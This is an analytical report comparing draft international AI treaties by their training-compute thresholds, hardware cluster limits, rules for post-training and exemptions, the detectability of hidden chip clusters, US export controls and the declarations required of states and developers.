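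## How the draft treaties divide training runs into tiers

Most of the drafts create their three tiers with two thresholds on training compute. The strict threshold, where the prohibition starts, varies among them by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The 1,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would reach the lowest in about 30 days and the highest in about 80 years.

### Where the prohibition begins

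Scher and colleagues set the strict threshold of the MIRI draft at 10²⁴ FLOP for a single training run. They define a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's parameters through a learning or search method, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Miotti's 2023 treaty, written with Akash Wasil, has a "Moratorium Threshold" at the same number, but it applies to AI systems themselves, not just to the training of new ones. States would have to ban developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any system above the threshold, with no exception for existing systems. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both developers have released their models' parameters for anyone to download. Read literally, Miotti's treaty would require everyone with a copy of either model to delete it.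 The MIRI draft would let them keep it but would ban training another model of that size. The Washington Naval Treaty, one of the MIRI draft's precedents, is closer to Miotti's treaty on this point, because it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

Two later plans would prohibit only much larger runs: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and three co-authors, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, lists a strict threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP for both. That is a thousand times the threshold for prohibition in the earlier proposal that Miotti put his name to.

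Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt all training above some threshold. They do not settle on a number, but mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example from other regulatory proposals. They call it an "initial ceiling", which sounds like a ban, but add that crossing it would trigger higher scrutiny, a much weaker consequence.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" with no fixed prohibition. It has one threshold, which AI Safety Institutes like Britain's would set. Above it, developers would have to submit to audits, and states would have to pause a project if the institutes found its risk unacceptable. A run of any size could go ahead if the institutes were satisfied.

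### The middle tier

The middle tier in the MIRI draft covers training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse one. Either country could therefore stop a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP by a company in the other.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a closely related text from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same thresholds but a looser middle tier. If the treaty body does not respond to a developer's report within 30 days, the training run counts as approved. The body can extend that period any number of times, but a state can appeal against excessive delay.

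Miotti's 2023 treaty starts its middle tier lower, at a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. The 1,000-chip cluster would pass it in about 42 minutes. Anyone who develops or uses a system in this tier must show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Each state decides which of these to require, and no foreign inspector has to approve anything. This tier covers more activity than the MIRI draft's middle tier, but its conditions could be far lighter.

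According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both require licences for training runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Both plans also limit the speed of computing clusters. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses the same lower boundary, 10²⁵ FLOP, to define general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The middle tiers of these two plans do not overlap with the MIRI draft's. The MIRI draft would prohibit every run that would need a licence under the two plans, and the runs it would send to inspectors are too small to need one. "Regulated" can therefore mean, in one treaty, a run that a university might want to do and, in another, a run that only a handful of companies could afford.

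### Post-training and older models

The MIRI draft sets a separate strict threshold of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, even if the developer resumes the original training on more text. Without this rule, a company could take a model already trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and, with the inspectors' approval, add almost 10²⁴ more. Under the rule, DeepSeek-R1 could receive at most 10²³ FLOP in one run, about 2.5 per cent of the compute that Scher and colleagues estimate went into it.

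The monitored threshold still applies because the draft counts fine-tuning as a training run, so post-training between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP needs approval. The rule also means that a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP can be approved for a new model but is prohibited for an older one.

These limits apply to single runs. For a model that is new under the agreement, they allow 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and then 10²³ FLOP of post-training. Neither the definitions nor the article on training contains a rule for adding up successive runs on one model, so a developer might propose 8 × 10²² FLOP of post-training and then propose the same again. Inspectors would see both proposals and could refuse the second. But nobody has to report runs below 10²² FLOP, so inspectors would not see a series of runs that each stayed under that threshold.

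Miotti's 2023 treaty bases its thresholds on the compute required to develop a system. This most naturally means all the compute, including what was used in the original training. If a company added 5 × 10²³ FLOP to a model that had used 6 × 10²³, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ and the resulting system would be illegal.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires an "application license" for modifications that increase a model's capability, with no particular compute threshold. This covers modifications that use little compute but greatly increase capability, which a FLOP limit would miss. However, someone has to decide what counts as an increase. Koopmanschap and Barten list no post-training threshold for Aguirre's plan.

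Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a technical way to keep a running total of the FLOP used to train a model. Secure processors attached to AI chips would issue a digital receipt with each intermediate result, and an auditor could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting values and add up the FLOP. The total would include both the original training and any later post-training. The hardware does not exist yet, and the method could not reconstruct the history of a model that predates it, so a treaty would still need a rule for older models.

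### Exemptions and international laboratories

The MIRI draft lets the treaty body make two kinds of exception. It can allow supervised runs above the strict threshold, and it can create a presumption of approval for a class of runs in the middle tier. For example, a hospital group that wanted to train a scan-reading model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would normally have to wait for the inspectors to agree, but with the presumption they would need a reason to refuse. A carmaker that needed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a driving system would have to obtain an exception for runs above the strict threshold.

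The treaty body's Director-General may deem any other activity safe, so almost any run could in principle qualify for an exemption if neither the United States nor China vetoed it. The draft from If Anyone Builds It instead requires a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, so ten votes could grant an exemption even if the United States or China objected. This makes it harder for one state to block useful projects, but also those it considers dangerous.

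Other proposals, several of which Scholefield and colleagues describe, allow larger runs only in a particular institution. In a companion paper from 2023, Miotti and Wasil assign development above 10²⁴ FLOP to a "Multinational AGI Consortium" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI). Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would let a joint laboratory develop models above 10²³ FLOP and would prohibit anyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose a similar arrangement, but define its levels by risk instead of FLOP. Their joint laboratory would take over above a "tolerable" level, and development would stop at an "unacceptable" one until adequate controls existed.

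Miotti's 2023 treaty is less clear about exemptions. It commits states to negotiate an agency that would research very powerful systems, but it does not exempt the agency from the moratorium. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international institute in their treaty. This fits a concern with loss of control, since an accident at a joint laboratory would be as dangerous as one at a company. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project only as one condition that states might set for lifting the restrictions. Others are strong controls on misuse and years of success in the field of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

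### The tiers compared

All thresholds in the table are in FLOP. The last row covers both the MIRI draft and the related one from the book's website.

| Draft | No conditions | Conditions | Prohibition | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | Up to 10²¹ | 10²¹ to 10²⁴: safeguards chosen by each state | Above 10²⁴, including possession and use | Appears to count toward the system's total |
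| *A Narrow Path* | Up to 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷: licence | Above 10²⁷ | Licence if it increases capability |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Up to 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷: licence | Above 10²⁷ | No separate threshold |
| Compute Pause Button | Below a threshold still to be set | No middle tier | Above that threshold, temporarily | No separate threshold |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Below a threshold still to be set | Above that threshold: audits | Pause if the risk is unacceptable | Left to the safety institutes |
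| MIRI draft and website draft | Up to 10²² | 10²² to 10²⁴: report and approval | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited above 10²³ |

Koopmanschap and Barten compiled a similar table from eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The prohibition thresholds in their table also range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, but some entries need careful interpretation.

Their entry for Miotti comes from *A Narrow Path*, and they do not include the 2023 treaty. Scholefield and colleagues credit Miotti and Wasil with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, which is where the 2023 treaty's middle tier begins. The two surveys' figures for Miotti differ by a factor of a million, and neither is the level at which the 2023 treaty's ban begins.

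The table lists a strict threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues, but their paper gives that figure only as an example. The same sentence of the paper gives an example for cluster speed, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which the table omits. The entry may well reflect what the group had in mind, since Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers. Joep Meindertsma, another co-author of the Pause Button paper, also belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, whose own proposal has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even so, it is safer to treat the number as an illustration.

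The MIRI draft's middle tier is at least as strict as a licensing regime, because a developer needs written approval from two governments and must show them its code and data first. Koopmanschap and Barten understate this when they describe the tier as a monitoring regime, in contrast to the licensing regimes of Miotti and Aguirre.

### Four training runs under each draft

Four examples show how much a run's tier depends on the draft. The first is a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train a small new model, which would take the 1,000-chip cluster about three and a half hours. The second is a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek-R1, which would take the same cluster 88 days. The third is a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s almost five months. The fourth is a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP to post-train a model that existed before the treaty, which would take 1,000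 chips about six days.

The table assumes that the developer has no exemption, and its totals are in 16-bit operations. Miotti's 2023 treaty counts 32-bit operations, but halving the totals to convert them would not change the tier of any of the three new models.

| Draft | 5 × 10²¹, new model | 3 × 10²⁴, new model | 5 × 10²⁶, new model | 2 × 10²³, post-training on an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
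| Miotti's 2023 treaty | Safeguards | Prohibited | Prohibited | Safeguards or prohibited, depending on the older model |
| *A Narrow Path* | Free | Free | Licence | Licence if capability increases |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Free | Free | Licence | Free if counted alone |
| Compute Pause Button, if set at 10²⁵ | Free | Free | Halted | Free if counted alone |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Depends on the institutes | Depends on the institutes | Depends on the institutes | Depends on the institutes |
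| MIRI draft and website draft | Free | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The drafts disagree most about the training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Every draft that sets a numerical threshold either prohibits this run or leaves it unregulated. None puts it in a middle tier, so negotiators who wanted a compromise would have to write new rules for runs of this size. PauseAI's figure is also above this size, so it doesn't provide a middle tier either.

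The MIRI draft is not the strictest in every respect. It would leave the smallest run, at 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, unregulated, while Miotti's 2023 treaty would require safeguards. The largest run is the only one that every draft with numerical limits would regulate, though two of these drafts would allow it with a licence.

The outcome is least certain for post-training an older model. Under Miotti's 2023 treaty, it depends on how much compute the model had already used. If the total stays at or below 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs safeguards. If the model were DeepSeek-R1, the developer would already be in breach for possessing it. Under Aguirre's plan and the Pause Button, the outcome depends on whether the original training counts. If it does, post-training would take a model that had used 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP past the 10²⁵ line, although the post-training alone is far below it.

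The conditional treaty can't be applied to these runs until the institutes choose a compute threshold and a method for counting compute. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training or also post-training and inference. For the fourth run, the counting method could matter more than the threshold.

### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

The drafts differ partly because their aims differ. Scher and colleagues want to stop the advance of general AI capabilities now, possibly for decades, before anyone builds human-level systems that could automate AI research. They therefore propose a strict threshold that some existing models already exceed. They also argue against waiting because, if someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, a treaty will have to police inference as well as training, which would be far more invasive. They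 acknowledge that their approach has downsides, including giving up beneficial capabilities and the American lead in AI.

Aguirre proposes closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence" and building something else instead. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP leaves a lot of room to build that alternative. The cap is 250 times the estimated compute for DeepSeek-R1, so developers could keep making larger models under licence before they reached it. It's harder to say how much room remains for the companies with the largest runs, because they publish little about their compute.

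Still, differences in aim explain only part of the gap. MIRI, Aguirre and Miotti all want to prevent superintelligence, yet their limits are a thousandfold apart. They also disagree about how much compute superintelligence would take and how much the world should give up for a larger safety margin. Scher and colleagues treat uncertainty about the compute needed as a reason for a low limit. Someone equally uncertain could choose a much higher limit if they thought the danger was further off or gave more weight to the benefits of new models.

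The strict threshold in Miotti's later plan is a thousand times higher than in his 2023 treaty, and the middle tier begins ten thousand times higher. A change in the estimated danger is unlikely to explain these increases. According to the treaty, dangerous AI will need less compute as methods improve, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. The higher figures may be a concession to what companies had already built. GPT-4 was well above 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty appeared, so a ban at that level, extending to possession and use, would have required companies to withdraw products they were already selling.

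The two drafts that set no number of their own have different priorities. Al Ramiah and colleagues focus mainly on ways to enforce a pause, such as chip registries and hardware limits, which could be used with whatever number states agreed on. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that builds on safety institutes' existing testing, and they think the public may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. Their approach would interfere less with harmless training runs than a cap would. But it depends on audits identifying the dangerous ones, and they quote the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

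The same difficulty affects licensing in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The safety of licensing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP depends on how well the authority can judge the model the run will produce, and Scher and colleagues argue that no regulator knows how to make advanced AI safe. Their own middle tier also relies on inspectors' judgement, but only for runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, where they expect a mistake to do much less harm.

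They do not expect states to accept such a limit at once, so they propose to build up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A duty to license runs above 10²⁵ FLOP might be acceptable as an early stage. The risk, from MIRI's point of view, is that the licensed runs would meanwhile produce more capable models, which the agreement's later limits on training would not remove.

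## How chips and clusters are divided into tiers

A limit on training compute is hard to enforce if developers can train in secret, so several drafts also limit hardware. If everyone with more than a certain amount of computing capacity must declare it, undeclared capacity can do only a limited amount of training in a given time. Scher and colleagues chose the hardware limit in the MIRI draft to make a prohibited training run on unmonitored chips "infeasibly slow". Hardware is also easier to check than a FLOP total, because an inspector can count the chips in a room at any time.

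The drafts limit total computing capacity because some chips are several times faster than others, though limiting the number of chips would be simplest. A capacity limit requires a common unit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a cap at 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, under which a developer could own five H100s or sixteen A100s, the H100's predecessor.

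### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Article II of the MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent as the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 SXM, the server version of the chip, which performs 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The article also gives this capacity as a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840. TPP comes from American export controls and takes account of precision as well as speed:

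TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because this counts as two operations. "Non-sparse" means the speed is measured without letting the chip skip some zeros, a shortcut manufacturers often use to advertise a higher speed. Bit length is the precision of the numbers being multiplied. At 16 bits, an H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, so the formula gives 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

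The same chip works twice as fast at 8 bits, on numbers half as long, so its TPP is still 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840. Other chips may have a different TPP at each precision. A chip that performs 500 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits would have a TPP of 8,000 at 16 bits, about half an H100-equivalent, and 16,000 at 8 bits, slightly more than one. Thirty of these chips would total about 15 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, below the MIRI draft's limit of 16, but about 30 at 8 bits. The draft adds up the TPP of each chip but does not specify which precision to use when the results differ.

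Neither measure includes memory, although a chip needs fast memory to train large models. Scher and colleagues accept the omission because they think speed matters more.

### What counts as one cluster

The MIRI draft's hardware tier begins at the "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s. This threshold equals 15,840 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 253,440 TPP. Every covered cluster must be in a facility that the state has declared, and must be monitored. Smaller sets may stay where they are.

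Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are working together on a job over any network. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so nobody should exceed it by accident.

A university laboratory that owns two servers with eight H100s each has exactly 16 H100-equivalents and is not covered. A third server in the same building would bring the total to 24 and make all three a covered cluster. If the laboratory already owned three servers when the agreement took effect, it could not avoid coverage by moving one across town, because Article V forbids splitting up chips for that purpose. It might have to move all three to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

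Suppose two companies in different cities each own 12 H100s, and a link of 10 gigabits per second connects them. They are outside the tier while they work separately. If they start training one model together, they form a covered cluster of 24 without any change in equipment. An inspector could check the first two tests by looking at buildings and cables, but the third depends on what the chips are doing.

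The definition lists a single GB200 NVL72 rack, which NVIDIA sells as one unit, as an example of a covered cluster. The rack contains 72 AI chips of a newer generation than the H100. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, the rack would have 4.5 times the permitted capacity. The number of racks or servers at a site is therefore a poor guide to whether the site is covered.

The location test could also cover people the drafters did not have in mind. It does not mention ownership, so if twenty customers each kept one H100 in a hosting company's building, the company would have a covered cluster. Enough powerful gaming computers in one building might also reach the limit. A gaming arcade or film studio might have to declare its machines, depending on which graphics chips count as AI chips, which the draft leaves to an annex.

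### What sixteen chips can train

Scher and colleagues assume that an undeclared developer would train at 8-bit precision with 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100's speed doubles to 1,980 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, and the utilisation halves it again, so each chip does 990 trillion useful operations a second. Sixteen chips do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Dividing the training thresholds by this speed gives:

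10²² FLOP ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) = 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) = 63.1 million seconds, or two years

At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, the same runs would take 18 days and five years.

The limit gives less protection against post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which the draft prohibits. Sixteen chips could reach that amount in 73 days, so someone who downloaded a powerful open model could break the ban without owning enough hardware to have to declare it.

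### Why the drafters chose sixteen

Besides considering training times, Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that hobbyists would not cross. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. They kept both the limit and the cost estimate in the 2026 conference version of their paper.

They also think a limit this low is "plausibly sufficient" to stop dangerous progress if the treaty restricts research too. Research on better training methods often needs considerable hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues past innovations and estimates how many a given cap would have allowed. If the trends it finds continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, over 60 times the MIRI draft's limit. At least half of such work would then have to take place in declared facilities. The analysis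 is preliminary, and innovations that need little hardware could still come from undeclared clusters.

The drafters are not sure that 16 H100-equivalents is the right limit, and write that the treaty body might have to lower it to, for example, 8. That would double the training times to about two weeks for 10²² FLOP and four years for 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower limit might not suppress much more research, since the study of innovations found that innovations' hardware needs vary so widely that even doubling a cap would have a fairly small effect. The main obstacle is enforcement, because small clusters are hard to find.

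### Speed limits in the other drafts

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* express their hardware tiers in FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten list a licensing threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and a prohibition above 10¹⁹ for *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and his co-authors, and 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ for Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Dividing each figure by the H100's 990 trillion FLOP/s gives the approximate number of chips.

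| Draft | No conditions | Conditions | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Above 16: declared facility and monitoring | None based on size |
| *A Narrow Path* | Up to 100 | 100 to 10,000: licence | Above 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Up to 1,000 | Above 1,000: reports and remote permission | Running one AI system at a speed above 100,000 |

The limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in the entry for Aguirre's prohibition comes from *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. It applies to the rate at which a model uses compute to produce outputs, not to how many chips a company may own. A company with 300,000 H100s could apparently run several separate systems on them, as long as none used more than about 100,000 at once. The lower threshold applies to hardware. Under the example rules in the essay's *Appendixes*, any cluster with fast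 internal links and a speed of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", who would also receive data on its use.

Aguirre suggests that the chips themselves could limit cluster size. Each chip would store a list of the chips it may connect to and block connections to any others.

The MIRI draft has the lowest threshold for supervision but no upper limit on cluster size. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could keep running existing models as long as inspectors could verify what it was doing. The draft allows this because its drafters want to keep today's AI services available while stopping the training of more capable models. *A Narrow Path* would not allow a cluster that large.

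The hardware prohibition in *A Narrow Path* would also limit training more tightly than the plan's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about precision and utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach the cap. In six months they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a sixth of the cap.

The MIRI draft's limit looks less strict compared with its own training thresholds. The largest cluster it leaves unsupervised could reach the prohibited level of training compute in two years. The equivalent cluster would take 32 years under *Keep the Future Human* and about 320 years under *A Narrow Path*. To get a comparable margin with its strict training threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft would have to require supervision of clusters of one or two chips.

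Any threshold fixed in FLOP/s applies to smaller clusters as chips get faster. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that its limits would eventually apply to much smaller clusters, and perhaps to single chips. If a future chip were ten times as fast as an H100, two of them would exceed the MIRI draft's limit.

### Which clusters can be found

Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They acknowledge that their own limit of 16 chips is well within this difficult range.

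Koopmanschap and Barten reach similar conclusions by considering how sites of each size look from outside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses about as much power as an ordinary commercial customer, of which there are millions. Sixteen H100s would draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as six domestic ovens.

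The table compares the chance of finding a site with the time the site would need to exceed a training limit, again assuming 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation. The assessments assume that nobody is hiding the site.

| H100s | Prospect of finding the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 117 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years |
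| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 117 days | 320 years |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | 2,000 years |

A strict training threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to enforce than one of 10²⁴. A secret developer would need a site with thousands of chips to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a few years, and satellites have a good chance of spotting such a site. But 100 chips in a container would be enough to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within four months. The MIRI draft is more cautious about training, which makes its hardware rules harder to enforce.

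Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for satellites rests on a single open study, in which a computer program examined images of data centres. The program identified every site in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state can also make its sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten write that, with active concealment, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

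Sales records offer another way to search for hidden clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would then have roughly a million chips, which is still enormous.

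For small clusters, the MIRI draft relies mainly on domestic authorities. A government can require owners to report, examine distributors' accounts and interview the technicians who build data centres. These powers should work reasonably well against a company hiding chips from its government, but they are much weaker when the government is helping to hide the chips. In that case, the draft relies on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

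### Declaring the largest sites first

The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to locate all covered clusters and move them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged option, in which states would declare and centralise sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and then progressively smaller sites.

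Under this schedule, inspectors would start with the sites that could break the training limits fastest and are easiest to check, and would gain experience before looking for small sites. Scher and colleagues compare this with the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But the schedule would also give states more time to hide chips. A government that wanted to keep 5,000 H100s could spread them among small buildings while inspectors were still checking the largest data centres.

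### Loose chips and new production

Chips in sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents may stay outside declared facilities. Their owners may not network them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. States must make "reasonable efforts" to watch for sales of more than one H100-equivalent and for people gathering chips into new clusters.

Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every such chip but decided against it. They expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the covered clusters, and they think whistleblowers would help reveal new ones. That expectation is important to the whole scheme because if even 1 per cent of the world's 20.2 million chips stayed loose, there would be about 200,000, enough for more than 12,000 sets of sixteen.

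The rules for new chips are stricter. Under Article VI, the treaty body tracks AI chips from the factory until someone installs them in a declared covered cluster, and a factory it cannot monitor must stop making them. Read literally, this would require even a single new AI chip to go to a declared facility, leaving no unrestricted tier. Yet the rule about monitoring small sales implies that private buyers could still obtain new chips. The drafters would need to settle whether a small laboratory could replace a broken chip with a new one.

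Article VI also sets different rules for different kinds of hardware. Transfers of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, but the United States and China would both have to agree to each transfer of machines for making them. Chips last only a few years, whereas a country that built a chip industry as a member and then withdrew could keep producing them for much longer. Other advanced chips, such as those in smartphones, could move freely between members, but sales to non-members would need authorisation.

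These distinctions require inspectors to recognise an AI chip. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this is currently feasible because AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. If tracking failed anyway, the treaty could ban the production of all new AI chips. That would leave no new chips to smuggle, but the world would lose the benefits of running existing models on new chips.

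### Graded chip rules in the United States

The United States already grades chips by performance, but it does so to keep the best ones from rivals, not to limit its own use. The first version of these export controls, from October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. NVIDIA responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links. In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and graded chips by total processing performance (TPP). Chips rated at 4,800 or more went into the top group. A second group covered some less powerful chips, which exporters could send to China after notifying the government.

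The episode shows that a networking test can fail if manufacturers can escape it just by slowing the links. The MIRI draft is less vulnerable because a cluster is covered if it meets any one of three tests. For example, seventeen H100s in one building are a covered cluster no matter how slow their links are.

The H100's 15,840 TPP is more than three times the 2023 threshold for the top group. In January 2026, however, the department stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell chips below 21,000 TPP to China and began reviewing them case by case, provided the chips also stay under a memory bandwidth limit. A country trying to stay ahead of its rivals can relax its limits as its own chips improve, but that is no reason to relax the limits in a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training.

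The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, also sorted countries into tiers. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a first tier with almost unrestricted access to advanced chips and a second with strict caps. Companies in the second tier could obtain more chips if they cut their supply-chain ties with China and met strict security standards. The rule aimed to keep second-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule also required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained above that level. Open models were exempt.

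Caps on chips do little if customers can rent chips abroad. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* therefore warned cloud companies that they risked aiding an export violation if they helped certain foreign companies train a model above the threshold. The MIRI draft would allow non-members to rent chips in member states, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Its country caps were therefore never really tested. Treaty drafters can use the caps as a model, but can't learn from them how well enforcement would work.

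President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had come closer to a treaty's cluster tier. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, it required data centres to report if they had both 100-gigabit networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. *Keep the Future Human* notes that this order, too, has since been rescinded. Fenwick pointed out that developers were learning to train models across several sites with slower connections, so a frontier model might never need a data centre large enough to report. The MIRI draft's rule on chips that work together would cover such a network, but inspectors would first have to discover that its sites were training the same model.

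## What each tier would require states and developers to declare

Under the MIRI draft, the required declarations depend on the size of the training run and of the cluster. A developer who trains a model with less than 10²² FLOP on 16 H100s or fewer has nothing to report. On 64 H100s, the same run still needs no training report, but the chips form a covered cluster, so the state must register them and accept monitoring of their use. Above 10²² FLOP, the state must report the run and the developer must wait for approval, whatever the hardware. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training unless the treaty body grants an exemption.

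Sixteen H100s are too few to require registration, but they can pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a university laboratory that trains a model on them might still have to host American and Chinese inspectors.

### Reporting a training run

Scher and colleagues make the state responsible for sending the report to the treaty body before training starts. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the treaty body can ask for any other documents. Its staff may study the code and data at the training facility or through a secure system. The state supervises and logs their access to the data, with safeguards against copying. If staff get too little access, the treaty body can refuse the run for that reason alone.

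The draft does not specify how long before the run the report is due, whereas the chemical declarations have fixed deadlines. In practice, the timing depends on the inspectors. One from the United States and one from China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it begins, and either can demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on the treaty body's whitelist. They may not take away data or storage devices.

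Developers often adjust a run during training, for instance when it becomes unstable. The treaty body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would report each one when making it. The treaty body could also ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. If monitoring revealed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, the treaty body could pause that run or a whole class of runs until it judged them safe. The draft sets no standard for "worrisome" and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that does not yet exist.

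The report also helps enforce the draft's limits on research. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a declared run as evidence that someone had done restricted research, so someone who reports a run honestly could incriminate themselves.

### The chip register

Each state must submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues would have the register include the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and their interconnects, the links that let them work together. Inspectors need to know about these links because they affect whether a cluster can train a large model or only run one.

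Moving AI chips, within a country or across a border, requires the treaty body's approval. The state must give at least 14 days' notice, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the chips can be moved first, but the state must give notice as soon as practicable. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the treaty body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from it without permission.

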